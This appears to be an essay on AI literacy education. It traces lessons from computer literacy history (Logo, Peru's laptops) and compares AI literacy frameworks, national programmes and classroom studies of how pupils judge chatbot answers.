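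Luehrmann recalled in *Should the computer teach the student…* (2002) that his first-year students at Dartmouth College wrote programs of 10 or 20 lines to calculate and plot orbits. To write one, a student has to turn Newton's laws of motion into exact steps, and if she has misunderstood the laws she will probably get the wrong orbit.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a similar case for young children. He helped create Logo, a programming language in which a child types commands to steer a "turtle" around the screen. *Programming-Languages as a Conceptual Framework for Teaching Mathematics* (Feurzeig, Papert and colleagues, 1969) presented Logo as a way to teach mathematics. Suppose a child wants to draw a triangle with equal sides. She knows that each angle is 60 degrees, so she tells the turtle to go forward and turn 60 degrees, three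 times. The turtle draws half a hexagon instead, because to draw the triangle it has to turn through the outside angle, which is 120 degrees. She can see that something is wrong and has a reason to work out what.

In his 1980 book *Mindstorms*, Papert extended his claims beyond mathematics. He argued that children who teach a computer to think also explore how they themselves think, and can do so without organised teaching. A year later, Feurzeig and two other colleagues listed seven general benefits of programming, including better planning and the habit of treating an error as something to fix.

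Fishman's 1980s article *The Classroom* reports that more than half of American schools bought a microcomputer within eight years of the personal computer's arrival. For a while, schools that had bought computers for drill increasingly used them to teach programming.

Luehrmann blames two events of the early 1980s for the end of programming as a general school subject. One was the arrival of VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, which could do in a minute the sorting and searching that students had worked hard to program. Students asked what the point of programming was. The other was a new Advanced Placement exam in computer science, a university-level test for school students, which turned programming into a specialist subject for a small and mostly male group. By 2002, Luehrmann wrote, most school computers were in laboratories where students practised word processing or spreadsheets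 for a "computer applications" class, and they rarely used these tools in other lessons.

This account comes from one participant, who was on the losing side. It suggests that schools chose applications because they were useful and easy to teach, rather than because anyone had shown that pupils learned more from them. Luehrmann had wanted programming taught within subjects such as physics and mathematics, but schools struggled to find enough teachers even for separate programming classes.

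### Did Logo teach children to plan?

A programmer has to break a task into parts and put them in order, so programming could plausibly teach people to plan. Pea and Kurland (1984), in *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills*, tested this at a private school in Manhattan. In each of two classrooms, 25 children shared six computers and averaged about 30 hours of Logo programming over the year. In keeping with Papert's ideas, their teachers gave little formal instruction and let them choose their own projects.

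The researchers then asked 32 children, half of whom were learning Logo, to plan the cleaning of a classroom shown on a transparent map. The children looked for the shortest route that would complete six chores, such as washing the blackboards and watering the plants. Finishing one chore before starting the next means crossing the room many times, so a good planner groups jobs by location. The shortest possible route scored 100, and a route 20 per cent longer scored 80.

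Over four months the average score rose from 65 to 80, and older children did better than younger ones, so the test could detect differences in planning. But the Logo children's scores did not differ significantly from the other children's. This first study was too small to settle whether Logo improved planning. On their last plan, the younger Logo children averaged 86 and the younger children without Logo 67, but with eight children in each group a gap that large could easily be chance.

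The second study, a year later, was larger and used a task closer to programming. Children gave commands such as "walk to the shelf" and "pick up the sponge" to an imaginary one-armed robot. The computer rejected impossible commands and calculated how long the robot would take. The teachers also gave more lessons in Logo. Half of the 64 children who did this task at the end of the year had learned Logo. On the third and final attempt, the Logo children's plans would take the robot an average of 1,162 seconds, compared with 1,135 for the other children's (both calculated from subgroup averages). The best possible time was 900 seconds. The Logo children were also no more likely to check their plans, or to improve an earlier plan instead of starting over.

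Pea and Kurland could not tell whether the problem was the language, the amount of practice or the teaching, but they thought the teaching was the most likely cause. They argued that Papert's method discouraged teachers from teaching and did not explain what to do instead. They still found it plausible that programming could improve thinking if teachers taught thinking skills explicitly alongside it, but their results are evidence against the claim that programming does so by itself.

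Another possibility is that pupils had not learned enough programming to apply it elsewhere. *A Study of the Development of Programming Ability and Thinking Skills* (Kurland, Pea and colleagues, 1986) found that many high school students had only a rudimentary understanding of programming after two years of classes.

In *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking*, republished on The Daily Papert, Papert objects to questions such as "does LOGO work?", calling them technocentric because they put the technology at the centre. What a child learns from Logo does depend on her teacher, her classmates and her project. But if critics can never ask whether Logo works, no result can count against its supporters' claims.

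### What did later research on transfer find?

Psychologists use the term "transfer" when learning one skill improves another. Later reviews found more transfer from programming than Pea and Kurland did. *Some Evidence on the Cognitive Benefits of Learning to Code* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez-Scherer, 2021) describes two of them. A 1991 review of 65 studies found that pupils who learned to program gained 0.41 standard deviations (SD) more in thinking skills than pupils who did not. A 2019 analysis of 105 studies found a benefit of 0.47 SD for skills other than programming, including 0.73 SD for creative thinking and 0.57 SD for mathematics, but no benefit for literacy.

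Much of this benefit disappears in fairer comparisons. In the 2019 analysis, programming pupils were 0.64 SD ahead on other skills when compared with pupils who had received no special teaching, but only 0.15 SD ahead of pupils who had done another activity designed to build the same skills. A school that wants better reasoning might therefore do nearly as well by teaching reasoning directly. Longer courses did not produce larger gains, which is some evidence against the idea that Pea and Kurland's pupils just needed more time, although the studies differed in many other ways.

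*Coding in Primary Grades Boosts Children's Executive Functions* (2019) reports two studies in Italy in which coding lessons around the start of school improved children's planning and ability to hold back hasty responses. The researchers suggest that children are especially responsive at this age, but they do not know whether older children would benefit.

A large trial in England showed the limits of transfer more clearly. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ScratchMaths* trial randomly assigned 110 schools to teach or not teach a programme in which pupils aged nine to eleven learned mathematics through Scratch, a visual programming language. After one year, pupils in the programme did better on a test of computational thinking, the step-by-step reasoning used in programming. After two years, their results in the national mathematics tests were no better than other pupils'. Many schools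 did not teach the whole programme, partly because teachers were worried about those tests, but those that did had no better mathematics results either.

### What happened when pupils got computers?

One Laptop per Child, a programme that began at MIT's Media Lab, set out to give children in poor regions a cheap, sturdy laptop called the XO. Like Papert, its founders expected children to learn a great deal by exploring and working together. Each laptop cost about $200, while Peru, the country that bought the most, was spending about $438 a year on each primary pupil.

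*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) reports a study of 319 small rural schools in Peru. A lottery had selected 209 of them to receive laptops, and the other 110 served as a comparison. After about 15 months, the schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil and the others had 0.12. In the programme schools, 42 per cent of pupils had used a computer at home in the previous week, against 4 per cent in the others.

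Average scores in mathematics and language were only 0.003 SD higher in the schools with laptops. Allowing for chance, the true effect probably lay between a loss of 0.10 SD and a gain of 0.11 SD. Pupils did not spend more time on homework or read more, although each laptop came with about 200 books and most homes had five or fewer. They often used the laptops for games, music and recording, and the software was not directly linked to what they were studying in mathematics and language.

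The laptops may have improved general thinking skills, as scores on tests of skills such as abstract reasoning rose by 0.11 SD. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the study, describes this evidence as inconclusive.

Fifteen months might be too short for teachers to work out how to use laptops well. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, therefore used ten years of data from 531 schools, and found no significant effect on academic performance, finishing school or going to university. In a 2026 summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, Cueto and colleagues report that they can rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 SD in the annual second-grade exams. The comparison schools began to receive some laptops in 2011, which would shrink any difference, but the results were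 the same in earlier years, when the gap in access was wider.

The summary also reports that pupils became better at using the XO laptop, but their skills with desktop computers improved only slightly and their internet skills did not improve. Teachers in the programme were supposed to receive 40 hours of training. They were 35 percentage points more likely than other teachers to have received some, yet their digital skills were no better. This is a reason for caution about step 4 of the argument for AI literacy, which depends on teachers being able to teach skills that many of them are still learning.

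Home computers may even do some harm. Vigdor, Ladd and Martinez (2014), in *Scaling the Digital Divide*, asked whether giving computers to pupils in early secondary school would reduce the gap between rich and poor. They used the records of more than 150,000 pupils in North Carolina from 2000 to 2005, which showed wide gaps in home computer use by race and family background. To isolate the effect of the technology, they compared the same pupils' test scores before and after they got a computer at home, and used differences in when high-speed internet reached each postal area.

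Getting a home computer was associated with a modest but lasting fall in reading and mathematics scores, and Vigdor and colleagues concluded that providing the technology to everyone would widen achievement gaps. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes in a family's life around the time it bought a computer may have affected the scores. The internet might explain why the results were worse than in Peru, where hardly any of the schools were online and laptops offered fewer distractions.

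### What carries over to generative AI?

The evidence on computers supports part of the case for AI literacy. Access alone did little for achievement, so a government that gives every pupil the same chatbot has no good reason to expect achievement gaps to close. But neither study of access tested whether lessons in computer literacy would have done better.

The evidence on Logo is a reason to test large claims for AI literacy lessons. A course might teach pupils to spot a chatbot's invented sources without making them more critical readers in general. To find out, researchers would have to test pupils on a task unrelated to AI and compare them with pupils who had spent the same hours on critical reading.

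Critics of AI literacy also warn that skills with today's tools will soon be outdated. The history of computer literacy supports this mainly for skills tied to one product. Children in Peru who had mastered the XO laptop were little better at using a desktop computer, even at the time. The spreadsheet program VisiCalc disappeared, but Luehrmann notes that Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Excel copied it with few changes, so a student who understood how a spreadsheet works could move to its successors fairly easily. Programming skills were also affected by change, since VisiCalc took over some of the tasks students had learned to program.

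Generative AI differs from these machines in two ways that limit the comparison. First, it can do the schoolwork itself. An XO laptop could not write a child's essay, so a child who used it badly mostly lost time. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment in Turkey, a plain chatbot raised pupils' practice marks but lowered their exam marks within a few sessions. Access to generative AI could therefore help or harm learning much more than access to laptops did in Peru.

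The second difference is that people can instruct a chatbot in ordinary language. Luehrmann's students had to understand a problem before they could program a computer to solve it, whereas a pupil can now ask for a working program in one sentence. Logo made children spell out every step, and their mistakes showed up in the drawing. A chatbot fills in whatever a vague request leaves out, so a pupil who has not thought the problem through can still get a plausible answer.

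## Do AI literacy programmes teach how AI works or how to use it?

Like the computer literacy courses of the 1980s, AI literacy programmes differ in whether they teach how the technology works or how to use it. They can also teach pupils when to distrust it or avoid using it. Almost every programme includes some of all three, so what pupils do in lessons is a better guide to its emphasis than its stated aims. Pupils who spend an hour training a small program on photographs are mostly learning how AI works, while those who spend it rewriting prompts are mostly learning how to use it.

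### Courses on how AI works

Two American bodies, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA), run AI4K12, a project to decide what every pupil should know about AI. Its best-known product is a poster, AI4K12's *Five Big Ideas in Artificial Intelligence*:

- Perception: computers use sensors to take in the world and extract meaning from the signals.
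- Representation and reasoning: they store information about the world in data structures and work out new information from it.
- Learning: they find patterns in data, which people usually have to supply.
- Natural interaction: they need many kinds of knowledge to talk with people and respond to their feelings.
- Societal impact: AI can help or harm, for example by serving some groups worse because the training data were biased.

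A navigation app can illustrate all five ideas. The phone senses where it is, stores the roads as a network with a travel time for each stretch, and searches for the quickest route. It predicts traffic from past journeys, and the driver can say her destination aloud. It may also send many cars down a quiet street where children play. A pupil could learn all five ideas without typing a prompt, because none of them is about using an AI tool well.

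AI4K12's draft guidelines, the *Gradeband Progression Charts*, spread the ideas over four age bands, from the first years of primary school to the end of secondary school. A later report, CSTA and AI4K12's *AI Priorities for All K-12 Students*, groups the essentials differently. It drops the separate headings for perception and natural interaction and adds "Humans and AI" and "Ethical AI System Design and Programming". The emphasis seems to have moved from what machines can do towards how people design them, though pupils would still be learning about AI rather than practising with it.

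MIT's *DAILy Curriculum*, one of the fullest classroom courses, has 22 lessons for pupils aged about 10 to 14 and takes about 32 hours. One lesson, Everyday AI's *Introduction to Supervised Machine Learning*, takes three 45-minute periods. Pupils use Teachable Machine, a free Google tool that learns to sort pictures. They give it photographs with labels such as "cat" and "dog", and it looks for patterns that separate the two groups, then predicts the labels of new photographs.

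In the version in MIT Full STEAM Ahead's *Activities for Grades 6-8*, the teacher gives pupils a biased set of photographs to train a program, without telling them it is biased. The program recognises cats better than dogs, and the pupils have to find out why. Suppose it gets 9 of 10 new cats right and 5 of 10 new dogs. Its total of 14 out of 20 may seem passable, but it does no better than chance on dogs. The pupils then collect their own photographs and train the program again. One aim of the Everyday AI lesson is for pupils to see that more data does not necessarily reduce bias if the data lack variety. For example, fifty more pictures of Labradors will not help the program much with a chihuahua.

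This is a good lesson because pupils cause the failure, diagnose it and repair it themselves, but it only partly explains chatbots. The cat and dog program chooses between labels it was given, while a chatbot composes its answer and can produce a sentence nobody has written before. Both can have gaps that come from their data, but a pupil who has fixed the dog problem still can't explain why a chatbot invents a book title. AI4K12's poster mentions large language models once, as one of the advances that make natural conversation possible.

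Shorter courses teach similar material. Day of AI's *AI Foundations for Middle Grades*, also from MIT, covers datasets, Teachable Machine, bias and the five ideas in two or three hours, less than a tenth of the time DAILy takes. Experience AI, from the Raspberry Pi Foundation and Google DeepMind, has a series of lessons that teach pupils aged about 11 to 14 how models depend on data and where bias comes in. Elements of AI, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor launched in 2018, is meant for adults and needs no programming. Learners work through the probability behind a spam filter by hand, an exercise few school courses include.

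### Courses on using AI

Technology companies are the main suppliers of lessons in how to use AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer schools training in their own tools, according to ABC News' *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (2026), an Associated Press story. The largest joint effort is the National Academy for AI Instruction, which the American Federation of Teachers, one of the two big teachers' unions in the United States, announced in July 2025 with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years. The funding comes to less than $60 a teacher, enough for a workshop or an online course but not for much coaching afterwards.

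In a typical lesson on using AI, pupils spend most of their time writing a request, looking at the result and trying again. In one activity from the OECD and European Union's AILit Framework, pupils compare the replies to two prompts that ask for feedback on the same idea, then work out which features of the better prompt made the difference. A pupil might find that "Is my conclusion good?" gets her some praise and a rewritten conclusion. If she gives the chatbot the essay question, asks which of her claims lacks evidence and tells it not to rewrite anything, she gets feedback she can act on and does the rewriting herself.

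Some prompting skills will become outdated. Chatbots have become much better at guessing what a vague request means, so tricks of phrasing that mattered in 2023 matter less now. Knowing what to ask for and what a good result looks like will probably remain useful, but this is largely knowledge of the subject. For example, a pupil who does not know what an essay's conclusion is for cannot ask for useful criticism of hers.

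Courses funded by AI companies do not always focus on prompting. Google DeepMind helped create Experience AI, which mostly teaches how AI works. Anthropic's free AI Fluency course, written with two academics, covers four skills: deciding what to hand over to AI, describing the task, assessing the result and taking responsibility for it. Only describing the task is prompting in the usual sense. Critics object to companies having any such role in schools, whatever the courses contain.

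### Courses on when to distrust AI

The school district in Charleston, South Carolina, which has about 50,000 pupils, combines AI use with great caution. It had no state guidance to follow, so in 2025 it approached AI for Education, an organisation that writes policies for school districts and trains their staff. Focus groups showed that nearly all the students used AI and that nobody had taught them how. The district wrote a policy first, and in the 2026–27 school year it is training teachers and older pupils, partly online and partly in person, in how AI tools work and how to use them effectively.

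At a session for staff in July 2026, the organisation's founder, Amanda Bickerstaff, asked an AI tool to create a map of the world. The map labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", and the label over Libya read "Africa". Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants to stop pupils trusting these tools too much.

The map demonstration is quick, but it may teach the wrong lesson. Everyone in the room could see the mistakes, such as Egypt labelled "Sopth", because they already knew the correct names. The errors that matter in schoolwork are those a pupil can't see, such as a plausible but wrong date or a study that does not exist. The mistakes also came from drawing. A current chatbot asked to list the countries of Africa in writing would almost certainly spell them correctly, so a pupil who concludes that AI is bad at geography has learned something false. The demonstration also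 works only while the tools keep failing at it. A teacher who tries it next year may get a perfect map and leave the class trusting AI more than before.

The student course takes pupils through situations such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper, and shows that the reply can include made-up studies, confidently presented as real. It advises pupils always to verify facts from generative AI, especially for classwork. It also warns them against giving a chatbot personal information, since companies may store conversations, use them for training or leak them. Ray Knauer, who teaches at a high school in the district, told the Associated Press that it is difficult to avoid scaring students away from AI without encouraging them to run to it.

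Supporters of critical AI literacy want pupils not only to be cautious but also to ask who builds AI systems, whose interests they serve and when to refuse to use them. Maha Bali, who teaches at the American University in Cairo, described one version in a 2023 blog post. It covers bias, inequality and ethics, but also how generative AI works and how to write effective prompts, so teachers who take this approach need not keep pupils away from the tools. Other teachers in this tradition consider refusal more honest and spend no class time on prompting.

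Several activities show what pupils might do in such a class. In one from MIT Full STEAM Ahead, pupils write instructions for making the "best" peanut butter and jelly sandwich, then compare them. Some aim for taste and others perhaps for speed or health, so each set of instructions contains an opinion about what "best" means. A teacher can then ask what a video app counts as the best next video, and who decided that. In another, from the AILit Framework, older pupils study screenshots of chatbots and apps for features that may be meant to keep people coming back, such as daily streaks, named characters, and replies that agree with everything.

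The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has a similar emphasis in its recommendation on AI literacy. It pays particular attention to what it calls the human dimension, meaning AI's effects on rights, democracy, people's minds and the environment. It also covers technological and practical dimensions, and warns against teaching the dimensions in isolation.

### What does the AILit Framework emphasise?

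The voluntary AILit Framework is the most ambitious attempt to combine all of this for schools. It divides AI literacy into four domains. Engage with AI is the foundation, in which pupils learn to recognise AI and judge its outputs and effects. Create with AI and Manage AI share the next level. In Create, pupils use AI to develop their own ideas, and in Manage they decide how to divide work between people and machines. Shape AI is the top level, in which pupils examine how systems work and how to improve them. The domains contain 19 competences, as the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* also reports.

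Each competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level, with a classroom activity for each. The levels are not tied to age, because an older pupil may be a beginner. One competence is choosing a suitable kind of AI for a task. Beginners watch a classmate play a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed rules, and see what happens when an item fits none of them. Intermediate pupils compare machines that follow rules, such as thermostats, with programs that have learned from examples, such as translation software. Advanced pupils take real cases, such as route planning, and argue whether to use rules, machine learning or no AI.

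None of these three activities requires an AI tool. Only six of the framework's 57 activities clearly require pupils to use a generative AI tool themselves, though a few more might. In many of the others, the teacher brings an AI-generated text or image to class.

The table below sorts the 19 competences by what pupils would mostly practise, judging from each competence's title and three levels. Knowledge of AI's effects on people and the environment counts as understanding.

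| Domain | Understanding | Use | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage with AI | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Create with AI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Manage AI | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shape AI | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 7 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Breaking a problem into parts for AI and monitoring AI while it works count here as judgement, but both could count as use, which would make the totals 9 for understanding and 5 each for use and judgement. Choosing a suitable kind of AI and the competence on copyright both need understanding as well as judgement. Understanding has the highest total however these cases are classified.

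That lead is weaker than it looks, though, because only five of the nine understanding competences are mainly about how AI systems work or how people build them. The other four concern where AI turns up and how it affects people and the planet: recognising its influence, noticing how recommendations narrow what people see, comparing its energy use and explaining how it spreads bias. Four of the five technical competences belong to Shape AI, a domain the OECD and European Union describe as more technical and possibly in need of extra time and support. They also accept that teachers cannot cover everything in equal detail, so a school short of time will probably drop this domain. It would then teach seven competences in judgement and only one that is mainly about how AI works, in which pupils describe how AI systems perform tasks.

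### How do other frameworks compare?

UNESCO published its framework for students in September 2024. Its 12 competences fall into four groups: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. Each group has one competence at each of three levels (understand, apply and create). The first two groups concern values and the other two technical knowledge. Even the "application skills" are largely about data, algorithms and programming, so a pupil could reach the top level without learning much about working with a chatbot. The framework is more technically demanding than the AILit Framework because UNESCO expects pupils to scope, design and refine a system of their own, and in many schools only the keenest will get that far.

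The US Department of Labor starts from the workplace. Its guide, *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework*, defines AI literacy as the ability to use and evaluate AI responsibly, with the main focus on generative AI. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued it in February as voluntary guidance and sent it to state education agencies and community colleges as well as job centres. There are five content areas, with five example topics in each:

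- understanding the principles of AI
- exploring its uses
- directing it effectively
- evaluating its outputs
- using it responsibly

By the same method used for the AILit Framework, 5 of the 25 topics are about understanding, 10 about use and 10 about judgement. The judgement topics mostly cover checking results, protecting confidential data and following the employer's rules. None of the 25 topics is mainly about deciding not to use AI, which is the subject of a whole competence in the AILit Framework. This difference probably reflects the audience more than any disagreement about AI, since employees can't always refuse to use software their company has bought, while pupils may learn more by doing without AI.

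The two frameworks differ on how people learn. The Labor Department says people develop AI literacy best by using AI on real tasks rather than reading about it in the abstract. The OECD and European Union say that simply interacting with AI tools does not build the competences in their framework. Both claims could be true if practice helps only when somebody structures it with comparisons, feedback and increasingly hard tasks, as the Labor Department recommends. But neither framework supports its claim with an experiment on teaching.

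The Labor Department also tells trainers that AI tools are "amplifiers of human input", whose effectiveness depends heavily on the user's skill and judgement. It presents this multiplier view of AI as fact, although the evidence for it is mixed.

### Estonia and China

National programmes differ just as much. Estonia announced its AI Leap in February 2025 and began it that September with about 20,000 students in the tenth and eleventh grades, aged roughly 16 and 17. The government and private companies share the cost. The programme gives students and teachers free access to leading AI tools, with OpenAI as its first technology partner, and the plan put teacher training first. The organisers intended to extend the programme in autumn 2026 to vocational schools and the next intake of students, about 38,000 more.

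The AI Leap is mainly a programme of learning with AI. Students are meant to use a chatbot in subjects such as history or chemistry, with teachers who know how to set work that still makes them think. What students learn about AI therefore depends on what those teachers choose to explain. A strong argument for this approach is that nearly all these students would be using chatbots anyway, and a school that supplies the tool has some influence over how they use it.

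Since September 2025, schools in Beijing have had to give every primary and secondary pupil at least eight lessons on AI a year, either as a separate course or within subjects such as science and information technology. Under China's national guidance from May 2025, young children try out AI applications, lower secondary pupils learn how the technology works and apply it, and older students design their own projects. The Ministry of Education wants AI education to be more or less universal in primary and secondary schools by 2030. It also tells primary pupils not to use open-ended generative tools on their own, so some may learn how facial recognition works before they are allowed to use a chatbot without an adult.

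Eight lessons of 40 to 45 minutes add up to about six hours a year, less than a fifth of the time the DAILy course takes. Over nine years of compulsory schooling, that is roughly 50 hours, which is substantial if each year builds on the last. Liu and Zhang's three schools, which include one in Shenzhen with an AI laboratory and one in Shangluo with a single old computer, could all teach the minimum number of lessons and still cover very different things.

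Estonia and China both teach how AI works and how to use it, but in a different order. Estonia gives older students AI tools and builds understanding around them, and teachers discuss how AI goes wrong. China starts years earlier by teaching how the technology works, and students use AI tools with restrictions. Estonia's order suits teenagers who already rely on chatbots for homework, but China's makes more sense for seven-year-olds.

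### Four lessons on false answers

Chatbots sometimes give false answers, and every programme covers this. The emphasis of the programme decides what pupils do about it.

A lesson on how AI works would show why language models make false statements, and a class can do this with one die. In an invented example, the teacher writes six true sentences on the board. Three read "The capital of France is Paris", two read "The capital of Italy is Rome" and one reads "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The pupils act as a very simple language model, which predicts each word by looking only at the word before it. On the board, "is" is followed by Paris three times, Rome twice and Madrid once, so a roll of 1, 2 or 3 means Paris, 4 or 5 means Rome and 6 means Madrid. When the pupils roll to complete "The capital of Spain is", they will be wrong five times out of six on average, although every sentence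 they learned from was true.

If the pupils may look back two words, "Spain is" always leads to Madrid and the error disappears. But when the teacher asks for the capital of Peru, the board has nothing on Peru. The rules still require a word, so the pupils roll the die and say Paris half the time. Real models use thousands of earlier words and learn far subtler patterns than a tally, so they get capitals right. They are more likely to go wrong on subjects people have seldom written about, such as a minor historian's third book.

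A lesson on use would teach pupils to reduce the errors. They might paste in the chapter they want explained, so that the chatbot works from a text they can see. They can also ask for links, turn on web search, and tell the chatbot to say when it is unsure. The Labor Department's list includes two of these habits, supplying relevant material and refining the request. These habits help, but the chatbot can still present a mistake as fact, and pupils may be less inclined to look for one after taking so much trouble over the prompt.

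A lesson on judgement would begin with an answer that AI has already produced. In one AILit activity, pupils plan a tourist's day in their home town, and the teacher gives them restaurant recommendations from an AI tool. They check in other sources whether each place still exists, then use their own knowledge to decide whether a visitor would like it. The topic is well chosen because pupils know their own town. But if an answer contains 12 factual claims and each takes three minutes to check, following the advice to "always verify" takes 36 minutes, and few pupils will do it. A useful lesson would have them choose and check the three claims that would do the most damage if they were wrong.

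A critical lesson would ask who is responsible when a chatbot gets something wrong. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. Pupils could argue both sides before hearing the result. They could also ask why companies sell a product that guesses. Kalai and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers' own tests encourage guessing. If a test gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is 20 per cent sure can expect 0.2 marks from guessing and none from admitting doubt. Developers who tune their models to score well on such tests will get models that guess.

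Each of these would fill a lesson. Teaching all four would use half of Beijing's yearly minimum on a single topic, so most schools will have to choose among them.

### Are the claims about AI settled?

Pupils also learn statements about what AI is. For example, the OECD and European Union's AILit Framework lists as knowledge the claims that AI lacks understanding and only simulates critical thinking and originality.

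Claims of this kind have gone out of date before. An earlier version of AI4K12's poster, AAAI's *5 Big Ideas in Artificial Intelligence*, told pupils that AI lacked the general reasoning and conversational abilities of "even a child". The current version drops the comparison and says that AI agents can reason about very complex problems but do not think the way a human does. A school that still displays the old poster is teaching something false. The sources that the OECD and European Union cite for the claim about critical thinking and originality date from 2016 to 2023, which is old for a statement about what AI can do in 2026.

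Better test results cannot settle whether AI understands anything. The philosopher John Searle argued this in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who follows a rulebook to answer notes in Chinese so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. The man does not understand a word, so Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding. The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand even if he does not.

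Experiments address the narrower question of whether a model that only predicts text can form any internal picture of what the text is about. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found that its internal numbers encoded which pieces were where on the board, and that altering those numbers changed its next moves to match the altered board. This counts against the idea that such models merely repeat surface patterns. It does not show that the model understands Othello as a player does, and one could accept the result and still agree with Searle.

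In a 2022 survey of language technology researchers, conducted before ChatGPT was released, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49 per cent disagreed. A curriculum that teaches either answer as fact presents one side of a dispute among researchers as settled.

The dispute matters in the classroom because pupils draw practical conclusions from it. A child who learns that AI does not understand maths may expect it to get her homework wrong. The AI will usually get it right, and she may then decide that her teacher knows little about AI. It would be more useful to warn her that a chatbot can sound certain when it is wrong.

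Teachers can fix much of this with small changes of wording. At the intermediate level of the AILit Framework, pupils make a poster or podcast to correct a common myth, such as "AI understands like humans". The words "like humans" make the statement much easier to reject, since a chatbot has learned from text without a body, a childhood or anything to lose. Older pupils could debate the blunter claim that AI understands nothing.

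## Does AI literacy teaching work, and how is it measured?

The case for teaching AI literacy depends on whether lessons change how pupils use AI and how well they judge its answers. Much of the research measures whether pupils feel they know more, but they can feel that without using a chatbot any better. In one classroom study, researchers gave pupils a chatbot two days after a workshop and recorded what they did with it.

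### A two-hour workshop in France

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a workshop in a French middle school with pupils aged 13 to 15. It began with how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can still be wrong or incomplete. The pupils then discussed faulty answers as a class and practised in small groups. Each group got a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, and revised it if the answer fell short.

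Two days later, 76 workshop pupils and 40 others from the same school each had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came on paper with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the researchers did not tell the pupils this. For a problem about plants wilting in salty soil, for example, an incomplete prompt might ask only why plants wilt. Pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged whether the chatbot's answer was correct, asked a further question if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

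| Result | Workshop pupils | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The biggest change was in follow-up questions, which workshop pupils asked about twice as often. They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. There is weaker evidence that they got better at telling good prompts from poor ones. They did slightly better on a measure that combined both kinds of prompt, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on doubts they already had.

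The workshop also seems to have made it safer for pupils to rewrite prompts. Pupils without the workshop scored about 4 points out of 20 lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept the good one, while workshop pupils scored no lower. Telling pupils to write their own prompts without teaching them what information a prompt has to contain might therefore make their work worse.

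The gain in final scores was about 1 point out of 20, or 0.3 SD. Even after the workshop, pupils accepted half of the poor prompts and earned little more than half of the marks.

The school's timetable decided which classes attended, so the workshop classes may already have been better at science. The analysis also treats pupils as if the researchers had assigned them individually, which makes the results look more certain than they are, because classmates share teachers and habits. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were the least interested, their absence made the workshop group's results look better.

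Two days is too short to show whether the new habits last. The pupils also had the chatbot throughout, so the study measures how well they worked with its help and does not show whether they learned more science. In Bastani and colleagues' Turkish experiment, marks with AI help and marks without it moved in opposite directions.

### Can a lesson make pupils too suspicious?

In a smaller study, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their final year of school to read one of two texts. The shorter one briefly introduced ChatGPT. The longer one also explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, showed examples of its mistakes and gave tips on using it. The pupils then decided whether to accept each of ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles.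 Four of the answers were wrong.

Pupils who had read the longer text accepted 49 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 56 per cent for pupils who had read the shorter one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The longer-text group also rejected 37 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 19 per cent, and this difference was probably not due to chance. Overall, the longer-text group made the right decision 57 per cent of the time and the shorter-text group 62.5 per cent. The longer text seems to have made pupils more suspicious without making them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, though they reported learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

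Rejecting the chatbot's wrong answers did not help much either. Across both groups, pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then chose the correct one from four options 22 times, or 32 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A pupil who cannot solve the puzzle herself gains little from distrusting the chatbot, which fits Toyama's view that technology magnifies the abilities people already have.

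Puppart and Aru tested 36 pupils, so their study could have missed a worthwhile reduction in over-reliance. The longer text also took only about three and a half minutes more to read. They cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance, and they suspect that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments.

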